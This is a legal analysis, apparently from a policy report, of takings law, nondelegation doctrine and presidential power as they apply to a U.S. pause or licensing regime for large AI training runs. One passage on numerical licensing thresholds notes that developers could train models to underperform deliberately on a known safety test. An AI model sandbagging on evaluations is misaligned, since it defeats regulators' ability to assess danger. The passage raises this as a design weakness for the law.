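The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Burton reasoned that the government had never occupied the mines and had no need for them or their gold. It wanted the mines to stop using scarce equipment and labor. He accepted that some regulations are takings, but said that losing the most profitable use of property does not necessarily make a regulation one. He also considered temporary economic losses insignificant compared with the lives and freedom that people lose in a war without compensation.

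Justice Harlan wrote in dissent that no other wartime order had expressly closed a lawful and productive industry, and that the owners had no other profitable use for their gold mines. He argued that the government got everything it wanted from the mines, just as if it had occupied them and left them idle, which would have required compensation.

Harlan relied on *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951). To avert a strike, the government had taken possession of most of the country's coal mines in May 1943. It flew the American flag over them, put up signs marking them as United States property and made the managers its agents. When one small company sued, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a taking. They disagreed only about the award of $2,241.26, which covered the part of the company's losses caused by government operation, mainly higher wages.

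The government would cite *Central Eureka* in defense of a pause, but Burton's reasoning depends partly on the war. In peacetime, a developer could fairly object that it was bearing a loss for everyone's benefit while the rest of the country gave up nothing. Burton's other reason would still apply, because the government would be stopping a use of the chips without acquiring anything. It would no longer apply if officials ran the data centers themselves, as they ran the coal mines. The Court has kept this distinction ever since, although Harlan reasonably objected that an owner may lose just as much either way.

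### A nuclear plant that never opened

Spent fuel from nuclear reactors contains plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate for use in new fuel. Governments or terrorists could also use the plutonium in bombs. In 1971 Allied-General Nuclear Services began building such a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. The company had a construction permit but needed a second license to operate the plant. Later that year, regulators let it keep building "at their own risk" while they reviewed the environmental effects.

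President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely in April 1977 because he feared the spread of nuclear weapons. That December, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ended most of the license proceedings. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but the owners never tried to revive their application. They sued for $500 million, according to the U.S. Claims Court's *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*.

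The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in such cases, ruled against the plant's owners in 1988. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States of America* (1988), a brief urging the Supreme Court not to take the case, gives two independent grounds for the ruling. One was that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public. The other was that the owners built the plant knowing they needed a license and that regulators had to consider national security before granting it. Officials had encouraged the project, but the court held that encouragement without a promise created no liability. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

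The safety ground is weaker today. *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) concerned a state law that stopped a man from building on two beachfront lots. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state had to pay for a total loss of the land's value unless it could show that existing property or nuisance law already barred the building. Describing the building as harmful was not enough. As an example of the exception, the Court said that the owner of a nuclear plant found to sit on an earthquake fault could not claim compensation for an order to remove it. A training run likely to cause a catastrophe might fall within that exception, but a run that officials merely cannot prove safe probably would not.

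The argument based on the owners' knowledge remains strong and fits a training license well. A developer that builds a cluster after Congress enacts the example statute knows that the Commerce Department may refuse permission to use the cluster for a large training run. Congress could strengthen the government's position by copying the nuclear procedure and warning applicants in writing that they build at their own risk.

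Suppliers would have an even weaker claim. In *NL Industries, Inc. v. the United States* (1988), a company had built a costly fleet to carry spent fuel to Barnwell, and the fleet became useless when the plant did not open. The Federal Circuit held that losing a customer in this way is not a taking. A chipmaker that lost orders because of a pause would probably fail on the same grounds, as would a software company that had built its product around a model that was never released.

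### The building moratorium at Lake Tahoe

The best peacetime precedent for a pause is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A regional agency could not finish its plan for protecting Lake Tahoe by the deadline, so it stopped development of vacant lots until the plan was ready. The Environmental Law Reporter summarizes the Supreme Court's holding that such a moratorium is not automatically a taking. The majority counted 32 months of delay, while the dissenters counted nearly six years, according to the California Planning & Development Report.

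The Court rejected the owners' argument that even a short ban on all use is a taking, but added that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve special skepticism. It did not decide whether the owners' individual losses required compensation, because they had not pursued that claim on appeal. *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* (Environmental Law Institute, 2002) therefore reads the decision too broadly when it describes the Court as holding that the moratorium did not require compensation.

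The owners treated the 32 months as a separate piece of property that had lost all its value. Kindermann and Yamachika, writing on a land-use law blog, explain that the Court refused to divide property by time, just as it had refused to divide it physically in earlier cases. A judge must compare the loss with the value of the whole property over its whole life.

Justice Stevens, who wrote the majority opinion, feared that officials who had to pay for every moratorium would rush their plans or skip planning. That concern also supports a pause that gives the government time to develop a reliable safety test, though it offers less support for a pause with no such work under way. In a passage reprinted in the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court was also unwilling to adopt a rule that would require compensation for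 ordinary delays in issuing building permits. The government should therefore owe no compensation for the 90 days that the example statute allows for a licensing decision.

### What a pause would do to a $10 billion cluster

A pause is not automatically a taking, so a court would weigh the factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower above the station, and the city refused because the building was a landmark. The Supreme Court found no taking. It considered the economic impact on the owner, the interference with reasonable "investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action, but gave no formula for combining these factors.

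The illustrative figures below assume that a hypothetical developer has just spent $10 billion on chips that lose their value evenly over five years, so each year of use is worth $2 billion. They also assume that the developer recovers 70% of that yearly value if the law permits other uses, such as serving customers or running weather models.

| Length of pause | Other uses of the chips | Value lost | Share of the $10 billion |
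|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Forbidden | $1 billion | 10% |
| 6 months | Permitted | $0.3 billion | 3% |
| 5 years | Forbidden | $10 billion | 100% |
| 5 years | Permitted | $3 billion | 30% |

In *Penn Central*, the Court cited earlier decisions that found no taking even though the property lost 75% or 87.5% of its value. By that measure, only the five-year shutdown with no other uses has an economic impact large enough to support a strong claim.

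Even then, the developer could not simply rely on *Lucas*, which concerned land. The Court wrote in that case that owners of other commercial property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless. A court would probably apply the *Penn Central* factors instead, and a total loss would weigh heavily for the developer. The government would respond that the court should measure the loss against more of the developer's property. If the court also counted a site and power connection still worth $5 billion, the loss would be $10 billion out of $15 billion, or two-thirds.

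A delay hurts owners of chips more than owners of land, because chips have a short working life. The trial judge in the Tahoe case found that owners there held a lot for an average of 25 years before building a house, so a 32-month wait was a small part of that time, and the land was still there afterward. A five-year pause would last for the entire working life of the chips in the illustration. Developers would welcome the test Justice Stevens suggested in a 1987 dissent, which asks whether a restriction lasts for a significant share of the property's useful life.

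Actual losses could exceed those in the table. New chips lose value fastest in their early years, as better ones appear, so the first six months of idleness would probably cost more than $1 billion. If every large developer had to find other uses for its chips at the same time, rental prices would fall, and perhaps none would recover 70%.

The developer's expectations depend largely on when it bought the chips. Before the example statute took effect, it needed no permission to train, so for chips bought then it has a much better argument than the owners of the Barnwell plant had. The government might reply that public calls for a pause since 2023 had put investors on notice, but that argument is weak because an open letter is not law, and Allied-General's warnings came from the agency that would decide on its license. The developer would have trouble on this factor for chips bought after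 enactment, although the Supreme Court held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) that buying property after a restriction takes effect does not automatically defeat a claim.

On the character of the action, the government would stress that it was preventing harm and taking nothing for itself. Developers would object, as Harlan did to the gold mine order, that the pause was aimed at a small group of companies.

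The 180-day halt in the example statute and the two-year pause on large runs would probably not be takings, because both leave the chips free for other work. On the same assumptions, the two-year pause would cost the developer $1.2 billion, or 12% of what it paid. An order to switch off the whole cluster for five years would be more likely to count as a taking, particularly if the developer had bought the chips before Congress acted.

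### Trade secrets and model weights

A licensing office might require a developer to hand over training methods, test results or weights, whose value depends on keeping them from competitors. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected that regulators were using its confidential data to evaluate other companies' products and could disclose the data to the public. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property. But the Court found no taking where the company had known the conditions when it submitted the data, a point the U.S. Department of Justice emphasized in the Barnwell case. Using or disclosing data submitted between October 1972 and September 1978 could be a taking, because the law at that time had promised confidentiality.

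The Commerce Department could therefore require information as a condition of a license if the statute stated in advance what officials may do with it. A promise of confidentiality would help persuade companies to cooperate, but breaking it could make the government liable. The government could also be liable if officials promised secrecy to developers that volunteer their models for the classified testing under Executive Order 14409, then disclosed what they learned.

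In *Monsanto*, the Court treated permission to sell a pesticide as a benefit for which a company could fairly give up some secrecy, but it later limited that reasoning. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that raisin growers had similarly given up part of their crop for permission to sell the rest. The Court disagreed because selling raisins is an ordinary use of property, and it distinguished pesticides as hazardous. Developers would compare training a model to growing raisins. The government's comparison with pesticides is stronger if the license covers only runs that pose a real danger and demands only information relevant to that danger.

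The government would find it harder to demand the weights of a model that a company trained before any license existed, because the company would get no permission in exchange. Testing a copy in a secure government laboratory might do little economic damage, but giving the weights to a competitor or publishing them could destroy most of their value, and the company would then have a strong claim for compensation.

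### Seizure, destruction and inspections

In *Horne*, the Court also settled that the rule for physical takings covers movable property as well as land. The government had required growers to set aside 47% of their raisins in one season and 30% in the next to support prices. The Court found a taking without weighing the *Penn Central* factors, even though growers kept a right to any money left over after the government disposed of the raisins. If officials carried off chips or took over a data center, the developer would not have to prove a particular percentage of loss.

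It is less clear whether the government would owe compensation if it ordered a company to delete a model's weights. The government would acquire nothing, but the owner would lose the whole property. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia have diseased cedar trees cut down to save nearby apple orchards without paying for the value of the cedars. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), it denied compensation for oil facilities that the Army had blown up in Manila as Japanese troops approached. The government could cite *Miller* if tests showed that the model could disable a water utility. Its argument against paying would be weaker if it ordered deletion only as a precaution and could have required the company to store the weights securely instead.

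Requiring AI companies to admit inspectors could itself be a taking. California required farms to admit union organizers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking because the owners lost their right to keep people out. It added that the government may generally require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit. That exception should cover a visit to verify a licensed training run, but it might not cover government monitors stationed permanently inside every data center, including those that need no license.

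### Why developers would usually get money instead of an injunction

The government can pay for a taking after it happens. For this reason, the Supreme Court refused in *Monsanto* to block the disclosure of the company's data. A developer that thinks a lawful pause has taken its property would therefore usually sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims while the pause stayed in force. A final ruling can take more than a decade. The gold mine owners lost in 1958, 13 years after the board lifted the order, and the owners of the Barnwell plant lost more than a decade after Carter's decision.

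Congress could not necessarily avoid paying compensation by ending a pause early. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the Court held that repealing a restriction does not remove the government's duty to pay if the restriction was a taking while it lasted. Dumas, in *Supreme Court Reaffirms the Importance of Land-Use Planning*, found the Tahoe decision somewhat surprising in light of the Court's earlier cases, including *First English*. But the two decisions are compatible, because the Tahoe case concerned whether a temporary ban is a taking at all.

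In a few situations the developer could seek more than compensation. The raisin growers in *Horne* had refused to hand over their crop, and the U.S. Supreme Court let them raise the taking as a defense and relieved them of the resulting fine. A developer could also seek an injunction if officials had no legal authority for the pause. In the steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the Court upheld an injunction partly because it was doubtful that the owners could recover compensation for an unlawful seizure. A developer that objects to an arbitrary decision or an unfair hearing would rely on due process, which allows a judge to set the decision aside.

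If Congress has properly authorized a pause, though, compensation is mainly a question of cost. The government estimated that losing *Central Eureka* could cost it between $30 million and $60 million. Switching off ten clusters like the one in the illustration for five years could lead to claims of $100 billion. Congress could avoid most of that by restricting only large training runs and leaving the chips available for other work. If it decided that the machines had to be switched off, it could set aside money for the owners in the same law. The Atomic Energy Act already requires compensation when regulators take over a private nuclear plant.

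## FCC v. Consumers' Research: how much discretion Congress may give a licensing agency

A developer with no claim for compensation could still challenge the licensing law itself by arguing that Congress has no power over training runs, or that Congress left officials to make decisions that only Congress may make. The first argument is weak. The strength of the second depends on the wording of the law and on whether the Supreme Court keeps the lenient test it reaffirmed in June 2025.

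### Congress's power over training runs

The hardest case for the government is a model that a company trains in its own building and never sells, but *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) helps the government even there. Two Californians used homegrown marijuana as medicine, which state law allowed, and none of it was sold or taken out of the state. The Supreme Court held that Congress could still forbid this because it could reasonably conclude that home growing, taken as a whole, would affect the national marijuana market. By the same reasoning, a model for internal use could affect national markets, because it replaces software and labor that the company would otherwise buy, and the company could start selling it at any time.

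MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* (2026), a law firm article, instead applies *Raich* to AI by pointing out that people who use a model consume bandwidth and electricity, which are themselves interstate commodities. That argument would let Congress regulate almost anything people do at home, so the national market in AI services is a better basis.

The best counterargument comes from *United States v. Lopez* (1995), in which the Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools. The government argued that gun violence affects the economy by raising insurance costs and harming education. The Court rejected this reasoning because it had no limit. A university that trains a large model purely for research could argue that its training run is no more commercial than carrying a gun, and that the risk of a catastrophe does not make it commerce.

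The university would probably lose, because in *Raich* the Court refused to exempt noncommercial growers when an exemption would undercut regulation of the whole market. The university would be right, though, that the government cannot rely only on the economic damage a catastrophe would do. Congress could make the law easier to defend in court by limiting it to runs on chips that have crossed state lines. It added a similar condition to the gun ban after *Lopez*, and appeals courts have upheld the revised ban.

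### The challenge to the telephone subsidy

The main recent decision on delegation, the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), concerned a charge that appears on phone bills. In 1996 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect money from telecommunications carriers and use it to subsidize service for rural areas, people with low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no rate or cap and required only that the payments be "sufficient" to support the subsidies. Each quarter the FCC sets the rate by dividing the program's expected costs by the carriers' expected revenue, and each carrier pays that percentage of its own revenue. In the first quarter of 2022 the rate was 25.2%. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, sued along with a carrier and several consumers, arguing that Congress had given away its power to tax.

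The Court upheld the program 6–3. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy the FCC must follow and the boundaries of its authority. She read "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum, so the FCC may not collect much more than the subsidies cost. Congress had also limited the subsidies to services that are affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already used by most residential customers. Kagan accepted Congress's description of the subsidized services as an "evolving level" because the FCC must apply the same criteria as technology changes.

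Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He regarded the payments as a tax and thought Congress had to set the rate or at least cap the total. He noted that the rate had risen from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% without any change in the statute, though he acknowledged that shrinking revenue from phone calls explained part of the rise. Kagan answered that a cap might not restrain the FCC, because the dissenters' approach would allow Congress to let it collect any amount up to $5 trillion.

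The example statute raises no revenue, so the dispute over tax rates would not affect it. It matters more that the two justices agreed Congress must give an agency more guidance as it gives the agency more power. Gorsuch added that an agency regulating a whole industry needs far more detailed instructions than one designing a tax stamp. A license for all large training runs would therefore need fairly specific standards. Even so, the Court has struck down statutes for giving too little guidance only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). One of those laws let the president ban certain shipments of petroleum without telling him when to do so. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for businesses throughout the country.

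The challengers also objected that the FCC relied on a private company, owned by an association of carriers, to estimate costs and revenue. The Court allowed this because the FCC could revise the estimates and made the final decision. The Commerce Department could similarly hire outside laboratories to test models if it decided each application itself. Congress would take a legal risk if it let the leading developers set binding standards for their competitors, because in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) the Court struck down a law that gave certain coal producers that kind of power over the rest of their industry.

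### Delegation and national security

Justice Kavanaugh joined Kagan's opinion but wrote separately that officials who carry out a law always have to make some policy choices, and that they are exercising executive power as long as Congress has given them guidance. He suggested that a stricter test could interfere with the president's authority to execute the laws. He also thought a stricter test had become less necessary, because the Court had recently restrained agencies through the major questions doctrine and by ending judges' deference to agencies' readings of statutes.

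Kavanaugh would give Congress even more room to delegate in national security and foreign policy. He noted that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine in those areas and reasoned that Congress usually means to give the president flexibility to protect the country.

The government would describe a training license as a national security measure because it is meant to prevent biological attacks and cyberattacks, while developers would call it ordinary domestic regulation of American companies. The government's argument would be stronger for rules that keep weights away from foreign spies than for rules that prevent accidents in a domestic laboratory. But no other justice joined Kavanaugh's opinion, and the Court's 2026 ruling against tariffs under IEEPA shows that a connection to foreign affairs does not always justify reading a statute broadly. Congress therefore should not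 rely on national security to justify vague wording.

### *Gundy* and the possibility of a stricter test

The lenient test nearly lost its majority in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had created a national registration system for sex offenders and let the attorney general specify how it applied to people convicted before the law passed. Herman Gundy, one of those people, challenged his conviction for failing to register. He lost 5–3, with Kavanaugh not taking part. Only four justices relied on the existing test, and they did so after reading the statute narrowly to require the attorney general to register earlier offenders as soon as feasible. Alito cast the fifth vote but said he would support reconsidering the doctrine if a majority were willing.

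Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Thomas. He argued that when Congress regulates private conduct, it must make the policy decisions itself, but may then leave an agency to fill in details or make a rule depend on facts that officials find. It may also give the president discretion over matters already partly within presidential power, such as foreign affairs. Gorsuch thought none of these categories covered the attorney general's power to decide whether about half a million people had to obey the law.

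The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change* describes the nondelegation doctrine as dormant since the 2025 decision, in which Roberts and Kavanaugh both sided with Kagan. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, stresses that the Court's precedents leave it free to strike down a statute in a future case. Both are correct. Three justices appear ready to apply the doctrine more strictly, but they would need two more votes. Gorsuch repeated his call for stricter enforcement in June 2026, in an opinion that no other justice joined. A licensing law might remain in force for decades, so its drafters have reason to prepare for his test as well as the current one.

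### Three ways to word the licensing standard

Congress could word the ground for refusing a license in several ways, listed below. The second is close to the example statute's "unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm". The figures in the third are illustrative.

| Ground for refusal | Under the current test | Under Gorsuch's test in *Gundy* |
|---|---|---|
| The run is not "in the public interest" | Probably valid if the rest of the statute gives the phrase a definite meaning | Probably invalid |
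| The run poses an "unacceptable catastrophic risk" | Probably valid | Doubtful unless Congress defines the terms |
| The model has at least a 1% chance of causing 1,000 deaths | Valid | Probably valid |

In 1943 the Court upheld the FCC's power to license broadcasters in the "public interest". Kagan emphasized that the justices had drawn the meaning of those words from the statute's purpose and its other requirements. If Congress gave the Commerce Department only the words "public interest" to guide AI licensing, the department could refuse a training run because it would use too much electricity, eliminate jobs or help an unpopular company. Such a statute would begin to resemble the petroleum law that the Court struck down in 1935. It would probably fail Gorsuch's test because the department would be choosing the purpose of the law.

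The words "unacceptable catastrophic risk" at least identify the danger, so the department could not refuse a run because of lost jobs. The government's best precedent is *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), in which the Court upheld a law requiring air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". The justices said they had never required Congress to specify how much of a harm is too much.

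Under a stricter test, the word "unacceptable" would make the statute harder to defend. In a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, Justice Rehnquist would have struck down part of the workplace safety law because Congress had avoided deciding how far to protect workers when protection is costly. Four other justices instead read the law as requiring a significant risk before the agency could regulate. They suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death would not be significant, while one in a thousand might be. A court could read an AI statute the same way, but Congress would do better to define a catastrophe by the number of deaths or the amount of damage, and to state whether the department may weigh a model's benefits against the danger.

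A numerical harm threshold fits Gorsuch's test best because Congress makes the policy decision and officials only find a fact, but nobody can measure that fact reliably. If the threshold were a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths, one team of officials might reasonably estimate the chance at 0.5% and another, using the same test results, at 2%. The first team would have to grant the license and the second would have to refuse it. The decision would still depend on the officials' judgment, but the number would make that harder to see. Kagan's $5 trillion example shows a similar weakness in numerical caps.

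Congress could reduce the problem by tying refusal to something testers can observe. For instance, the department might refuse a license if the developer's previous model took control of a standard test network in more than five of 100 attempts. Officials would then have much less room for judgment. But developers who knew the test in advance might train models to do badly on it, and the test would become outdated, so Congress would have to let the department change the details.

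The example statute sets the computing threshold at 10^27 operations, which satisfies either test. Letting the department lower the threshold as training methods improve should be valid under the current test if Congress supplies criteria, as it did for the FCC's evolving subsidies. That power is more vulnerable under Gorsuch's test, because the department would decide who has to obey the law, as the attorney general did in *Gundy*. Congress could instead write the adjustment into the statute, for example by halving the threshold whenever the department finds that the computation needed for a specified ability has halved.

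### Why a new statute is safer than an old one

If Congress does not act, an agency might try to license AI under an existing statute. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) shows how that could fail. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually understood this to mean making each plant run more cleanly. In 2015 it decided that the phrase also covered shifting electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. It projected that coal's share of the country's electricity would fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030.

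The Supreme Court held that the EPA needed clear authorization from Congress for such a large decision and did not have it. Roberts was skeptical partly because the agency had found a sweeping new power in a provision it had rarely used, after Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program.

An AI license under an old statute would raise the same suspicions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, can act against "unfair" business practices under a 1914 law. If it declared that training a large model without permission was unfair, a court would probably ask why nobody had noticed this power before. MBHB expects courts to doubt that agencies can regulate AI under statutes that old, and Mark and Scher conclude that the major questions doctrine makes new legislation necessary.

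*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) adds a second obstacle. Fishing companies objected to a rule that made them pay for government-approved observers on their boats, although the statute was unclear about who should pay. Under a 1984 precedent, *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research* points out that Kagan cited the decision when she read the FCC's powers narrowly. Such readings can save a statute from a nondelegation challenge but leave the agency with less power.

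Neither decision would weaken the example statute much, because the statute expressly grants the licensing power. In *Loper Bright* the Court also recognized that Congress may deliberately give an agency discretion, and gave "reasonable" as an example of a word that does so. A judge reviewing the department's finding of "unreasonable risk" would mainly check that the department stayed within the statute and explained its decision properly.

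The department could still face legal challenges if it reads the new law too broadly. Congress should define "training run", because otherwise judges would decide whether the term includes retraining a finished model and whether several smaller runs count as one. Developers would probably also challenge repeated use of the power to halt a run for 180 days. Four halts in a row would last almost two years, and a developer could reasonably argue that Congress had not clearly authorized an indefinite pause.

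### An independent AI regulator after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The example statute puts the Commerce Department in charge of licensing, and the president can fire the commerce secretary at any time. Someone who distrusts that arrangement might prefer a commission whose members the president could remove only for misconduct or neglect. Congress gave that protection to members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of Mark and Scher's models for AI licensing.

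The Supreme Court largely closed off this option in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a 6–3 majority, held that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld it. He reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who exercise it for him. The FTC exercises that power because it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

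A commission that granted and refused training licenses would apply federal law to private companies in much the same way. It could not rely on the exception for the Federal Reserve. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors on the same day because of the institution's distinct history, and a new AI regulator would have no comparable history.

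Congress can still create a commission with members from both parties, but the president could remove them at will. The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways to limit one party's control, including quorum and supermajority requirements. On a five-member commission with no more than three members from one party, a four-vote rule would require support from both parties.

These rules could leave a licensing agency unable to act. After the firings, the FTC had only two members left, and an AI commission that needed four votes could neither grant nor refuse a license with so few. The example statute gives the department 90 days to decide but does not state what happens if it misses the deadline, so Congress would have to choose a default. If a missed deadline meant approval, every run could proceed while the commission had too few members to act. If it meant refusal, a president could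 impose a pause by firing commissioners and leaving their seats vacant.

Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that some decisions should depend on expertise, not on who is in favor with the president. Gorsuch agreed with the majority's result but shared part of her concern, warning that a president could now combine the powers of many agencies against a business he disliked. Kavanaugh had proposed in 2025 that the Court either let presidents remove the heads of independent agencies or restrict what Congress may delegate to them. *Slaughter* adopted the first solution, which weakens the case for the second. Gorsuch concluded instead that limits on delegation matter more now that the president controls whatever Congress delegates.

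His warning applies directly to a license that a few companies need for their most important products. Since Congress can no longer rely on independent commissioners to resist political pressure, it has to rely more on precise standards, written reasons and judicial review. Gorsuch also noted that Congress may struggle to take power back, because a president can veto the repeal and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Congress could avoid that problem by making the licensing power expire after, say, five years, so that the president would need a new law to keep it.

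## The steel seizure case and the Defense Production Act: could a president order a pause alone?

Congress could take years to pass a licensing law, and a president who feared a disaster sooner might order developers to stop training. President Truman acted without Congress when he took over the country's steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court stopped him.

### Why the Supreme Court stopped the steel seizure

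The United States was fighting in Korea when the steel companies and their union failed to agree on a new contract. A federal board could not settle the dispute, and the union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. President Truman believed a shutdown would endanger soldiers in the field, because nearly all weapons contain steel. A few hours before the strike was to begin, he ordered the secretary of commerce to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running. The secretary told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government.

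Congress had provided several legal options that Truman did not use. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let the government ask a court to delay a strike for up to 80 days. The Defense Production Act (DPA), then less than two years old, let the president requisition property, but the government called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Another law allowed the seizure of plants that failed to fill defense orders. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either seizure law. Truman twice reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action.

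The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). The decision came on June 2, 55 days after the order. Justice Black wrote that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. He found no statute that authorized the seizure, and noted that in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment allowing the government to seize plants during emergency strikes. He also held that the president's role as commander in chief did not justify the seizure, because keeping labor disputes from stopping production was a job for lawmakers. He added that the president's duty to execute the laws "refutes the idea that he is to be a lawmaker".

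Black's reasoning applies closely to an AI pause. He objected that Truman's order worked like a statute because it gave reasons for a policy, announced the policy and authorized an official to write further rules. An executive order telling the Commerce Department to license training runs would have the same structure. The government had warned that a strike would cause a national catastrophe. Black did not dispute this but held that Congress alone makes the laws "in both good and bad times". Proof that large training runs are dangerous would therefore help Congress defend a statute, but it would not give the president new power.

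The government could point out that a pause, unlike the steel seizure, leaves the companies in possession of their facilities, in this case data centers. That difference would matter more in a dispute over compensation than in one over presidential power. Black's main objection was that the president had made the policy himself, and a pause by executive order would have the same fault.

### Jackson's three categories and an AI pause

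Courts now rely less on Black's opinion in *Youngstown* than on Justice Jackson's concurrence. As Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, Jackson had publicly defended the seizure of an aircraft plant in 1941. When the government quoted him, he answered that a judge could not treat an advocate's statements as authority, even his own. He thought the president's power depended on what Congress had done about the subject, and he described three situations.

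The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, because he then has his own powers and all those Congress can delegate. Suppose Congress has enacted the example statute and the commerce secretary, on the president's instructions, halts one training run for 180 days after finding an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A developer who sued could win only by showing that the department had misapplied the statute or that the Constitution forbids the halt no matter who orders it. If the president instead used the statute to stop all large runs for two years, he would be acting without Congress's authorization, because the statute sets a limit of 180 days and requires a finding about each run.

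When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, Jackson wrote, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory. Suppose a model running in a company's data center is breaking into hospital networks, the company cannot stop it, and no statute covers the situation. If the president ordered the company to switch off the data center for three days, he could cite the *Prize Cases* (1863), in which the Supreme Court upheld President Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, ordered before Congress had met to authorize it. A court might well accept a short order against an attack in progress, although the *Prize Cases* concerned a civil war, not a company's faulty product. A two-year pause on all developers to prevent a possible attack by a future model would be much harder to defend, because Congress would have time to act.

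The president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, because he can then rely only on constitutional powers of his own that Congress cannot limit. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had passed several laws on taking private property and Truman had followed none of them. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* quotes his warning that courts must examine such a claim with caution because it threatens the balance between the branches of government. If Congress voted down a bill giving the president power to pause training and he ordered a pause anyway, a developer could compare that vote with the amendment Congress rejected in 1947. Bills that Congress has not passed are weaker evidence of opposition, since most bills die for reasons unrelated to their merits.

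Under the law in December 2026, a court would probably strike down a general pause by executive order, whether it regarded Congress as silent or as opposed. *Trump v. Slaughter* increased the president's control over federal officials but gave him no new power over private companies. He would need an existing statute that authorizes a halt, and the DPA is the candidate that supporters of a pause have examined most.

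### What the Defense Production Act allows

The original DPA had seven titles. Congress let four expire in 1953, including the one with the requisition power that Truman had found too cumbersome, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president therefore could not use the act today to seize a data center. The remaining powers let him do the following.

| Power | Can it compel work? | Can it demand information? | Can it stop work? |
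|---|---|---|---|
| Title I: priority contracts | Yes | Only as needed to fill and enforce the orders | Only by displacing other work |
| Title I: allocation | Yes, by directing resources to defense uses | Only as needed to carry out the allocation | Possibly, if the work uses resources needed for defense |
| Title III: incentives | No | Only from companies that accept the terms | Only at companies that accept the terms |
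| Title VII: information gathering | No | Yes | No |
| Title VII: voluntary agreements | No | Only from companies that agree | Only at companies that agree |

Priority contracts are the most familiar of these powers. When the government rates a contract, the supplier must accept it and complete it before unrated work. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine. Federal agencies used ratings during the COVID-19 pandemic to get masks and ventilators delivered on the government's schedule, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

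In theory, the government could give a developer so many rated orders for computing that it had no capacity left for training. But the government would have to pay for the computing and have some use for it. In the earlier illustration, a year's use of a $10 billion cluster was worth $2 billion, so occupying it for two years would cost at least $4 billion. A judge would also ask whether the orders met a real need or were a disguised ban.

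Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production for national defense. It could subsidize a chip factory on the condition that the owner sell only to developers that accept outside audits. A company that dislikes the terms can refuse the money, and large developers can raise their own. The fund that pays for these incentives can carry over at most $750 million in uncommitted money each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Defense Department has requested about $30.4 billion for DPA activities in the 2027 budget year. Funding on that scale would make the conditions harder to refuse, but much of the request is for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

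Title VII contains two powers that bear on AI. One of them, section 705, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to carry out the act. The Commerce Department has mostly used it to survey particular industries. Officials could use it to require a developer to describe a planned training run, but not to make the developer wait for their approval.

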